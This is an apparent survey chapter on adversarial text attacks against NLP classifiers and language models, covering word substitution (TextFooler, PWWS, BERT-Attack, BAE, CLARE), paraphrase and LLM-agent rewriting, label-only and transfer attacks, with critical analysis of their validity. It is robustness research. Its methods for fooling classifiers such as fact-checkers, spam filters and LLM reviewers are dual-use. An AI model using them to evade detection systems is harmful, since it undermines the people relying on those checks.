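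Some of the texts that pass all these checks are plainly invalid. Morris and colleagues found a review in which "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the new text negative. They concluded that TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic attack came from its more lenient constraints. When they tightened those constraints, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

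### PWWS: ranking by importance and available gain

TextFooler ranks words before checking whether they have useful replacements. A word can matter greatly to the classifier and still be a poor target if all its synonyms affect the model in the same way it does. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes this into account. Ren and colleagues published this attack in 2019, the same year as TextFooler, and it uses synonyms from WordNet as candidates.

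PWWS calculates two values for each word. The first is its saliency, S, which is the drop in the correct label's probability when the attack masks the word. The second is the largest drop that any one synonym can cause:

ΔP(w) = F_Y(X) − min_c F_Y(X with c in place of w),

where c ranges over the word's synonyms. The attack then multiplies this drop by a weight based on the saliency:

H(w_i) = [exp(S_i) / Σ_k exp(S_k)] × ΔP(w_i).

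Each word already has its best synonym from this calculation. The attack makes these replacements in descending order of H until the label changes.

In the earlier example, suppose that masking a word has the same effect as deleting it. The remaining numbers are again invented, and the weights cover only these three words:

| Word | Saliency | Weight | Best synonym | Drop from best synonym | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
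| superb | 0.55 | 0.43 | brilliant | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| clever | 0.25 | 0.32 | cunning | 0.30 | 0.095 |
| story | 0.02 | 0.25 | fib | 0.20 | 0.051 |

TextFooler starts with "superb", but PWWS puts it last because replacing it with "brilliant" hardly changes the prediction. PWWS replaces "clever" first, then "story". Including the other words would reduce all three weights by the same factor, so the order would stay the same.

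The available drop usually affects the ranking more than the saliency does. A word with a saliency of 1 gets only e (about 2.7) times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0, while the drops can differ by a much larger factor. Here the drop for "clever" is ten times the drop for "superb".

PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement, while TextFooler tests candidates only for the words it reaches. PWWS's approach is practical because WordNet lists few synonyms for each word. If PWWS used TextFooler's 50 neighbours per word, ranking the words in a 20-word review could take 1,000 queries. PWWS also measures each synonym's effect on the original text, so it can miss a replacement that works well only after another edit. TextFooler tests candidates in the edited text, so it can find such combinations if the edits follow its fixed ranking of words.

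The choice of WordNet largely determines whether the edited texts are valid. TextAttack's *Generating adversarial examples for NLP models*, a guide to the library, lists no constraints for PWWS, though the recipe leaves stopwords unchanged. The recipe has no sentence check to reject a synonym that fits the wrong sense. WordNet lists "fib" as a synonym of "story" because a story can be a lie, so the attack could produce "A moving fib with a superb cast and a cunning ending". A reader could easily mistake this praise for mockery, even though every replacement is a dictionary synonym.

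A greedy search can also miss adversarial examples that are possible with WordNet's synonyms. In tests by Zang and colleagues, a genetic algorithm found more of these examples than a greedy search did with the same synonyms.

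## Replacements and paraphrases written by language models

TextFooler and PWWS look up substitutes for a word without considering the sentence around it. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor". A list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke", which means "without money" and doesn't fit this sentence. A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to produce "terrible". BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all from 2020, therefore take their candidates from such a model. These candidates fit the context but may not mean the same as the original word.

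### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses an ordinary copy of BERT to attack classifiers, including ones built from BERT. The attack masks each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then keeps only a fixed share from the top of the list. It then runs BERT on the sentence and takes the K most probable tokens at each position as candidate replacements.

The attack leaves every word visible while BERT makes these predictions. If a mask hid "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the sentence would favor "cat" over "dog". Leaving the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to it, and a single pass supplies candidates for the whole sentence. The attack removes stopwords from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. It then replaces words in order of importance, much like TextFooler, but stops at the first candidate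 that changes the label instead of looking for the most similar one.

Rare words need an extra step because BERT splits them into pieces and predicts a token for each piece. In an invented example where K is 3, BERT splits "forgettable" into "forget" and "table". It predicts "forget", "regret" and "predict" for the first piece and "table", "able" and "ful" for the second, which gives nine combinations. Some are words, such as "regrettable", "predictable" and "forgetful", and others are not, such as "predictful". The attack ranks the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and keeps the K with the lowest values.

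If BERT splits a word into t pieces and each piece has K candidates, there are K^t combinations, so three pieces with 50 candidates each would give 125,000. Replacing such words still helps the attack. On Yelp reviews, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 5.1% when the attack included them and 7.1% when it skipped them.

The published results for BERT classifiers compare the attack with TextFooler. In the entailment tasks, both attacks edited the second sentence.

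| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler, BERT-Attack) | Queries (TextFooler, BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1%, 4.4% | 1,134, 454 |
| Fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7%, 1.1% | 4,403, 1,558 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5%, 12.4% | 60, 16 |
| MNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2%, 8.8% | 78, 19 |

BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler and made less than half as many queries on every dataset, but TextFooler was stronger on SNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues think that using context to choose replacements works less well in very short sentences, which give BERT little context. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate replacements, because the two attacks also have different constraints.

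### BAE and CLARE: inserting and merging words

BAE hides the word it will replace, so BERT predicts substitutes from the surrounding words alone. It takes the top 50 predictions, drops those that are a different part of speech from the original, and requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and edited texts. It can also insert a word to the left or right of an important word, without the part-of-speech check.

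Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy on reviews after each one.

| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 30.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replace only | 36.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| BAE, insert only | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replace or insert at each word | 11.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
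| BAE, replace and then insert | 14.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

With replacements only, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT classifiers on all four datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words predicted by BERT may not disturb a classifier fine-tuned from the same parameters. BAE's replacements beat TextFooler on three of the four datasets when the classifier was an LSTM, which is consistent with this explanation. Allowing insertions as well made BAE much more effective. For 24.3% of the reviews in MR, replacement alone failed but an attack that could choose between replacing and inserting succeeded.

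CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, has three kinds of edit and can make any of them anywhere in the text. It can replace a word, insert one (changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend") or merge two neighbouring words into one (changing "New York" to "York"). For each possible edit, it puts a mask in the text and builds a set of candidates,

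Z = { z : p(z | context) > k and sim(x, x_z) > ℓ }.

Here p is the probability that a masked language model gives to word z, x_z is the text with z filled in, and sim is the USE similarity. The thresholds k and ℓ control fluency and similarity. From this set, CLARE picks the word that gives the correct label the lowest probability. At each position, it keeps whichever of the three edits lowers that probability most. It then applies the kept edits one by one, starting with the one that lowers it most, until the predicted label changes.

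Like PWWS, CLARE orders its edits by what each one does to the prediction, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE rank the words before they have any candidates. The results on AG News, where the original stories had an average perplexity of 62.8, include two versions of CLARE with a threshold removed:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 0.69 |
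| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| CLARE without the similarity threshold | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.70 |
| CLARE without the fluency threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.61 |

Filtering TextFooler's synonyms for fluency more than halved its success rate, so much of its success depended on words that did not fit the sentence. CLARE's fluency threshold lowered its success rate by 16.6 points, while its similarity threshold lowered it by 3.3. So most of the candidates that could have fooled the classifier failed because they read badly, and few failed only because their meaning was too different.

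CLARE's similarity check is also looser than it appears from the formula. It compares each edit separately with the original text, so, as with TextFooler, several edits together can change the text more than the threshold allows.

Insertions suited AG News because its topics depend heavily on nouns. About 48% of CLARE's insertions went into noun phrases, and 64% of its replacements changed nouns. In one story, CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television" and "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", the company the story was about, and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to business. Adding such edited texts to BERT's training data lowered CLARE's success rate by 18 points and accuracy on unedited stories by only 0.2 points.

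### Why a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning

Suppose a reviewer writes "The film was great" and an attacker hides the last word. A masked language model then fills the gap in "The film was ___". It might give "great" a probability of 8%, "good" 7%, "awful" 3% and "greatly" almost nothing (these figures are invented). A fluency threshold of 1% would reject "greatly" but accept "awful". The model has no basis for favouring praise over criticism because the word that showed the reviewer's opinion is hidden. A part-of-speech check would also accept "awful", since it and "great" are both adjectives.

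Garg and Ramakrishnan recognise the problem and point out that BERT may suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on the sentence encoder to reject such candidates. A simplified encoder shows why this is difficult. Imagine that it adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, that all these vectors have the same length, and that different words in the sentence are unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0. If an attacker replaces one of n words, the similarity of the two sentences is

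(n − 1 + c) / n,

where c is the similarity of the old word to the new one. The other n − 1 words match exactly and dominate the result.

Ordinary word vectors place antonyms close together. Suppose c is 0.7 for "great" and "good" and 0.5 for "great" and "awful". In a ten-word review, replacing "great" with "good" gives a sentence similarity of 0.97, and replacing it with "awful" gives 0.95. An unrelated word gives 0.90, so BAE's threshold of 0.8 would accept all three. A threshold of 0.96 would reject "awful" here, but in a twenty-word review the same replacement would score 0.975 and pass.

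Real encoders take account of word order and context, but they have a similar problem. "The film was great" and "The film was awful" share a topic, a structure and most of their words, so an encoder that represents what a sentence is about may place them close together, even though a sentiment classifier has to separate them.

Insertions get even higher similarity scores. In the simplified encoder, adding an unrelated word to a sentence of n words gives a similarity of √(n / (n + 1)), or about 0.95 for ten words, because all the original words remain. Inserting "not" would give the same score. Among BAE's four versions, insertion alone had the highest average USE similarity. In one of CLARE's examples from MNLI, a character tries to cast a spell "but nothing happened". The attack inserts a word to make this "nothing unexpected happened", which leaves open the possibility that the spell worked.

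Human ratings and USE similarity scores can also rank attacks differently. Texts edited with both BAE's replacements and its insertions had a higher average USE similarity to the originals than texts edited with replacements alone. But human judges rated them less natural (roughly 3.7 versus 3.9 on a five-point scale) and were less likely to give them the original label. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence that USE is a poor measure of whether an edit preserves meaning.

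When Li, Ma and colleagues increased the number of candidates per word in BERT-Attack, the attack succeeded more often and USE similarity fell by less than 2%. They concluded that the extra candidates were all reasonable, but the similarity would also have stayed high if some of them were antonyms. They acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or irrelevant words. The attack's antonym dictionary removes only the pairs it lists, and the attack doesn't use it for news topic classification or entailment.

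### Paraphrasing whole sentences

An attack can also rewrite the whole sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a neural network to restate a sentence in a grammatical structure chosen in advance. In one example, it turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning is almost identical, but an LSTM sentiment classifier labelled only the original correctly.

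The network learned from more than 50 million pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair came from the English side of a Czech–English collection, and the other was a machine translation of the matching Czech sentence. A parser worked out the grammatical structure of both. During training, the network received one sentence and the structure of the other, and had to produce that second sentence.

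To attack a classifier, the user supplies a template that gives only the top two levels of the paraphrase's grammatical structure. The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full structure, and another writes the paraphrase. Iyyer and colleagues drew ten templates at random from the twenty most common. They discarded paraphrases that shared too few word sequences with the original or had a sentence similarity below 0.7.

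On SST film reviews, at least one controlled paraphrase caused an error for 41.8% of the test sentences. Plain back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back, caused errors for 20.2% with the same number of attempts. About 77% of the crowd workers' labels for the controlled paraphrases matched the original sentences' labels. Some failures came from templates that left no room for part of the sentence. For example, one paraphrase of a review that began "moody, heartbreaking" dropped both words.

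Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, make equivalence of meaning an explicit yes-or-no constraint. They translate a sentence x into Portuguese and French and back again, which gives each possible paraphrase x′ a probability P(x′ | x). This probability alone is misleading because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. They therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

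S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

A paraphrase's score is its probability divided by the probability that the model returns the sentence unchanged. If these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20 for one sentence, and 0.005 and 0.02 for another, both paraphrases score 0.25, although the first is ten times as probable as the second. A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008, a threshold chosen to agree with crowd workers' judgements, so it can be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

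Some mistakes pass the threshold, so Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to check the results. In 300 comparisons on film reviews, the highest-scoring paraphrase fooled the classifier and kept the meaning in 78 cases. People who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten attempts and immediate feedback, succeeded in 76. The number rose to 99 when people chose from the program's five highest-scoring paraphrases, which shows that the automatic score did not always rank a good paraphrase first.

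They also turned the changes into rules that apply to many sentences. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. The method selects rules by first discarding any that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. It then repeatedly adds the rule that fools the classifier on the most new sentences, giving more weight to close paraphrases. After developers added sentences edited by 16 of these rules to the training data, the classifier's error rate on edited versions of reviews it had classified correctly fell from 12.6% to 3.4%.

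### Constraints and search without matching words

Many of the constraints on word replacement stop working when an attack rewrites the whole sentence. The two sentences about watching a child suffer have nine words each, and all nine differ when compared position by position. A 20% cap on changed words would therefore reject the paraphrase, even though its only new word is "the". Edit distance also measures the change poorly. Often no single word replaces another, so the attacker can't check a replacement's part of speech or word vector and has to compare the two texts as wholes.

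Paraphrasing also changes the search. TextFooler can measure how much each word matters and keep a useful replacement while it works on the next word. A paraphraser usually changes several things at once, so when the model's confidence falls, the attacker doesn't know which change was responsible. Iyyer and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues produce a list of complete sentences and try them. This takes few queries but explores only a tiny part of the possible rewrites.

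The same difference affects a recent comparison in Bangla. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested a paraphrase attack, back-translation through English, TextFooler and BAE. They required a similarity of at least 0.7, as measured by LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. The attacks targeted five sentiment models that had already undergone adversarial training. Averaged over four datasets, the success rates were 15.3% for paraphrasing, 21.5% for back-translation, 32.1% for TextFooler and 54.2% for BAE.

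Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the requirement that a paraphrase be fluent and faithful. But their pseudocode generates only one paraphrase or back-translation per text, while TextFooler and BAE can try many replacements and use the model's scores to choose among them. The gap may therefore be largely due to this difference in search. They did not ask people to check the rewrites, and they say that one of the successful paraphrases they print changed the meaning of the original. They also warn that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts.

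### Rewrites by large language models

A large language model can follow instructions about what a rewrite must preserve and can use the results of earlier attempts to write the next one. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) uses both abilities to attack systems that judge whether a claim is true. These systems retrieve evidence and then compare it with the claim, so a rewrite can succeed by making the system retrieve the wrong evidence or misread the right evidence.

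One language model, the attacker agent, rewrites the claim. If the rewrite fails, a second agent examines the attempt and its results, then revises the attacker's instructions. The agents see only whether the victim answered "true" or "false". For claim x with correct label y*, a rewrite x̃ has to meet four conditions:

S(x̃, x) ≥ τ, Sem(x̃, x) = 1, Coh(x̃) = 1 and f(x̃) ≠ y*.

S measures similarity, Sem checks that the core assertion is unchanged, Coh checks that the text is coherent, and f is the victim classifier. Sem is meant to catch changes in meaning that similarity scores can miss. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge closed in 1932" could easily pass a similarity threshold, but they assert different things. Sem also suits this task well because rewording a claim doesn't change whether it is true if the assertion stays the same.

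The attack succeeded on 46.92% of claims on average across two academic systems and two commercial services, using about ten queries. Earlier attacks that did not use the victim's gradients reached at most 26.56%. Bethany and colleagues report that human evaluations confirmed the rewrites were coherent and kept the meaning of the claims. They also found the rewrites harder to read than the originals. Simplifying the text before the victim processed it reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65.18%.

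*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) requires the same four conditions. Other attacks limit perplexity instead of using a yes-or-no check for coherence. For example, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) targets a language model that scores research papers. It accepts a paraphrase only if its perplexity stays within a set multiple of the original's. This prevents clumsy writing, but the attack still relies on a similarity threshold to preserve meaning. It also shows the writing model its previous paraphrases and their scores, so part of the search happens through the prompt.

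*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares people with three language models at rewriting statements to fool a text-based lie detector. Each attacker could rewrite a statement up to ten times and saw the classifier's feedback. Nobody edited or selected the models' rewrites during the attack, but human raters assessed them afterwards. Validity is unusual here because the correct label depends on whether the author was lying, which a reader generally can't tell from the statement. Raters can still judge whether a rewrite makes the same claims as the original.

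## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker with label-only access can't rank words the way TextFooler does. In the invented example "A moving story with a superb cast and a clever ending", only deleting "superb" changes the label, so the other ten words tie. A long review may have no single word whose deletion changes the label. The attacker can't compare synonyms for "superb" either, because the label stays positive with each one.

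A service can easily hide its confidence scores to make attacks harder, as *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes an early label-only attack, points out.

### Starting from a text that already fools the model

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reversed the usual search. Their attack begins with a heavily edited text that the model already mislabels, then makes it as similar to the original as it can. For an original text X and an edited text X*, the problem is to

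maximise S(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X),

where S is USE similarity and F is the victim model. TextFooler treats similarity as a condition and searches for the wrong label. Here the wrong label is the condition and similarity is what the search improves. The attacker can compute similarity without the victim model, and it changes a little with every edit, so the search always has something to follow. The victim only has to show whether the wrong label has survived.

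To find a starting point, the attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. The synonyms come from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and must be the same part of speech. In the eleven-word example, suppose that replacing "moving" with "stirring" and "superb" with "sumptuous" leaves the label positive, but also replacing "clever" with "cunning" makes it negative. (The labels and similarities in this example are invented.)

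The attack then tries restoring each original word separately:

| Restored word | Edited text | Similarity to the original | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | A moving story with a sumptuous cast and a cunning ending | 0.80 | negative |
| superb | A stirring story with a superb cast and a cunning ending | 0.83 | positive |
| clever | A stirring story with a sumptuous cast and a clever ending | 0.86 | positive |

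"Moving" is the only original word that can be restored without correcting the label, so the attack restores it and leaves the other two replacements in place. If several words had qualified, the attack would have restored them one at a time, starting with the one that gave the highest similarity, and stopped when the next restoration would have corrected the label.

A genetic algorithm then looks for better replacements. For each word that still differs from the original, it tries all the synonyms and keeps the most similar text that the model still mislabels. Changing "cunning" to "smart" makes the label positive again, but "crafty" keeps it negative and raises the similarity to 0.83. Changing "sumptuous" to "wondrous" instead gives 0.82. Crossover could combine "wondrous" with "crafty" for a similarity of 0.85, but if the model labels that text positive, the attack discards it. The best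 result is then "A moving story with a sumptuous cast and a crafty ending", which TextFooler also found using probabilities.

This is expensive, because checking one word's synonyms can take 50 queries. The population can hold 30 texts, so a single round could use about 1,500. When Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler, they reported accuracy, words changed and grammatical errors, but not queries. These are some of the results for BERT:

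| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after the label-only attack | Words changed (TextFooler, label-only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7%, 10.7% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1%, 3.1% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0%, 12.2% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 5.2% | 18.5%, 16.7% |

The label-only attack did better than TextFooler on three of the four datasets despite having less information, partly because it keeps improving the text after the label changes, while TextFooler stops. The two attacks also search different spaces. TextFooler rejects replacements below a minimum similarity, whereas the label-only attack sets no minimum and only discards results with more than 25% of their words changed. On SNLI, the label-only attack's final texts had an average similarity of just 0.45.

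Most of the reduction in words changed came from restoring original words. On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, restoring originals lowered this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm lowered it to 3.1%. The starting point still affected the final texts on Yelp, where 15.3% of words were changed when Maheshwary and colleagues started with random words, instead of 6.7% when they started with synonyms.

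Human judges gave 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews and 92% of the attacked SNLI pairs their original labels. But one published SNLI example is doubtful. Its first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence. BERT's prediction changes from entailment to neutral, and neutral is arguably the correct label for the altered pair.

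Later attacks keep the random start but try to improve the text with fewer queries. *LBA* describes three of them. TextHoaxer estimates a gradient in the embedding space and uses it to choose each substitute. LeapAttack moves back and forth between real words and continuous vectors, which makes the estimated gradient more useful for choosing words. HQA-Attack estimates which positions matter and uses an intermediate synonym to choose the direction in which to change each word, so it doesn't have to query every synonym.

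### PivotAttack: words that hold the label in place

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. They look for a small "pivot set" of words that keeps the label the same even when the other words change, then replace the words in that set. For a set S, they estimate

p_S = E_{z∼D(z|S)} [ 1(f(z) = f(x)) ],

where z is a randomly altered copy of the text x that keeps every word in S. The expression inside the brackets is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so p_S is the share of altered copies that keep the label.

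Each query tests one altered copy, so the attacker must decide which sets to test more often. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. PivotAttack keeps a range of plausible values of p_S for each set and uses its queries where the ranges leave it unclear which set is best. It starts with single words, keeps the best one and adds words until p_S reaches 0.85. In the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" scores highest but is below the threshold, and adding "character" brings the set above it.

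The attack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding, choosing the candidates that keep the sentence most similar to the original. But replacing these words may not change the label, even if keeping them is enough to preserve it. In "a superb and wonderful film", keeping "superb" might be enough to preserve a positive label, but replacing it would still leave "wonderful".

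The statistical guarantee is also weak at the published settings. Liang and colleagues set the allowed error probability, δ, to 0.85, so a set needs only a 15% chance of meeting the threshold. If all five altered copies keep the label, the formula for the initial lower bound on p_S gives δ^(1/5), or 0.97. With a conventional δ of 0.05, the bound would be 0.55.

The bandit can use up to 80 of the 100 queries in the main tests. Testing five copies for each word of an average 18-word MR review would take 90 queries. Unless the attack shares samples between candidates, it therefore runs out of queries before it has properly compared even single words. This may explain why choosing the pivot words at random lowered its success rate against an LSTM on MR only from 50.6% to 46.0%.

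The victims also included BERT and two small language models, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. "Zero-shot" means that the model received only instructions, without training on the task. These are some of the success rates with 100 queries:

| Victim | Dataset | PivotAttack | Best of seven other attacks | Maheshwary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 47.5% | 41.3% | 36.6% |
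| BERT | Yelp | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | MR | 62.2% | 60.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | MR | 32.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

Yelp reviews in this test averaged 133 words, so the attacker had fewer queries than the average review had words. PivotAttack's highest success rate was 93.5%, against zero-shot Qwen2.5 classifying Yahoo questions into ten topics. The model labelled only 23.7% of the unedited questions correctly, and all seven other attacks had reported success rates above 82%, so this result is only weak evidence of PivotAttack's effectiveness.

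The attacks in this comparison have different search spaces. VIWHard, for example, takes its replacements from a masked language model instead of an embedding, and PivotAttack raises its limit on the share of words changed above 10% while it has queries left. With the limit fixed at 10%, PivotAttack's success rate against the LSTM fell to 47.2% on MR and 14.4% on Yelp, slightly below the best competing results of 48.3% and 14.5%. Its lead over those attacks may therefore come from the looser limit.

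### LBA: checking candidates before querying

LBA starts with the same random replacements as Maheshwary and colleagues' attack but improves them by sampling. It picks one of the replaced words at random, proposes another synonym and decides whether to query the classifier with the new text. This decision uses only information the attacker already has, so rejected proposals use no queries.

The attack favours a proposed text x′ with a high value of

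π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x).

A is higher if the proposal changes a position that was often edited in earlier successful texts. Q measures quality as a weighted sum of USE similarity (0.25), the reduction in words changed since the random start (0.50), a grammar score (0.15) and a perplexity score (0.10). As printed, the formula gives less fluent text a higher perplexity score, which is presumably a mistake. The attack compares π for the new and current texts, with an adjustment for similarity, and sometimes accepts a lower value to avoid getting stuck. It can also return to a word it has already changed, while the earlier attacks tend to settle one position before moving to the next.

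The query budgets depend on the length of the text, from 50 to 150 for MR and from 400 to 1,000 for IMDB. The victim models are a convolutional network, an LSTM, BERT, Llama 2, Vicuna and a GPT-4o model. All five label-only attacks in the comparison have the same success rate, 90.66% against BERT on MR with 50 queries, because they use the same random start. An attack counts as successful once this start finds a text that the victim mislabels, and the later steps only improve that text. The shared start makes the comparison fairer than PivotAttack's, but it means the comparison tests only the quality of the texts, not the ability to find them.

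These success rates are far above those in PivotAttack's tests. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LeapAttack succeeded on 37.6% of reviews in PivotAttack's tests and 93.57% in these. The two groups attacked different copies of BERT and accepted very different amounts of editing. In its successful attacks, LeapAttack changed an average of 5.0% of the words in PivotAttack's tests and 17.0% in these.

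To check validity, *LBA* reports how often GPT-4o gave the attacked texts their original labels. The paper calls this the consistency rate, or CR. It counts only texts that had already fooled BERT, so it isn't the share of all reviews that an attack could turn into valid adversarial examples. Ten volunteers also labelled 50 attacked reviews from each method. The results on MR were:

| Attack | Words changed, 50 queries | Words changed, 150 queries | CR, 50 queries | Human accuracy, 100 queries |
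|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 30.95% | 24.14% | 60.61% | 62.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 15.76% | 66.11% | 66.0% |
| LeapAttack | 23.63% | 14.66% | 65.45% | 67.5% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 14.42% | 62.38% | 65.2% |
| LBA | 14.03% | 12.05% | 66.20% | 70.4% |

GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, so its agreement with the original label fell by about 25 points on LBA's texts. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%. In some of the disagreements, the edit changed the review's sentiment, but in others it may have fooled GPT-4o as well. This is plausible because LBA succeeded on 71.68% of MR reviews when it attacked a GPT-4o model. The volunteers' score of 70.4% suggests that many of the reviews had become misleading for people too, though the paper gives no human score for the unedited reviews.

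With 50 queries, LBA changed far fewer words than TextHoaxer, but their CRs were almost identical. Making fewer edits doesn't help much if those edits change the words that carry the opinion. GPT-4o gave longer reviews their original labels more often after the edits. On IMDB, it did so for 91.88% of LBA's texts, compared with 93.3% accuracy on the unedited reviews.

The texts also read badly. GPT-4o rated only 38.03% of LBA's MR texts as fully understandable, and that was the highest share of the five attacks. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks", which helped turn Llama 2's answer from positive to negative. A reader could probably still tell that the reviewer liked the restaurant, but would very likely notice the edit.

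### OASIS: running several attacks in turn

Different attacks succeed on different texts, so an attacker can try another when the first one fails. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a set of seven existing label-only attacks. They tested possible sequences on 100 MR reviews with BERT as the victim, aiming for a high success rate and few changed words. They chose HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, which learns from its earlier edits which words matter. They then used this sequence unchanged on other models and datasets.

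Each attack starts again from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence ends when an attack produces a text that the classifier mislabels, with at most 10% of its words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9. The attacks draw their replacements from different sources, so their search spaces differ even though the final checks are the same.

| Victim | Dataset | HQA-Attack | VIWHard | TextHacker | OASIS |
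|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SST-2 | 36.5% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 52.3% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | Yahoo | 55.6% | 27.7% | 21.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yahoo | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yahoo | 18.7% | 38.5% | 14.2% | 51.5% |

The second and third attacks added less than a point to HQA-Attack's result against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. HQA-Attack did poorly against the zero-shot version, and VIWHard made up much of the shortfall. Running several attacks therefore protects the attacker from relying on one that works poorly against the victim model.

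The case for automatically searching for a sequence is weaker. Chen and colleagues call testing every sequence impractical, but seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three. Their genetic search, with a population of 30 and up to ten generations, could evaluate about as many. They also report that running the three individually strongest attacks in order succeeded on only 49.5% of the Yahoo questions for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, while HQA-Attack, the first of the three, succeeded on 55.8% alone. Running more attacks after it should not lower the success rate if the budget and checks are the same, so the two tests probably differed in some way.

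The final checks do not guarantee readable text either. One SST-2 result that passed them begins "coldly are now two signs that m. night shyamalan", even though its similarity to the original had to be at least 0.9.

### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks avoid most queries to the victim by preparing texts on substitute models, and *SEP-Attack* uses four substitutes at once. To attack BERT, for example, it uses two related models, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attacker sees the substitutes' probabilities and combines them as

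δ(x′) = Σ_n w_n [ M_n(x′, y) − max_{y′≠y} M_n(x′, y′) ],

where M_n(x′, y) is the probability that substitute n gives to the correct label y. The expression in brackets is that substitute's margin in favour of the correct label, and w_n is its weight. A low or negative δ means that the substitutes together lean towards a wrong label.

Nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four sets of weights. For each set, it replaces important words until the text is further from the original than the final limit allows, then restores the words that matter least. This corrects some of the mistakes in the initial importance ranking. After ten rounds for each set, it has 40 candidate texts. It ranks them by whether similar texts also fool the substitutes, because a text that works only in one exact wording is less likely to fool the victim.

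The attack prepares these texts without any information from the victim, but it then submits up to ten of them and counts as successful if any one causes an error. A spammer might not need to see the filter's decisions, since one delivered message could be enough. An attacker who has to know which text worked would still need the predicted label.
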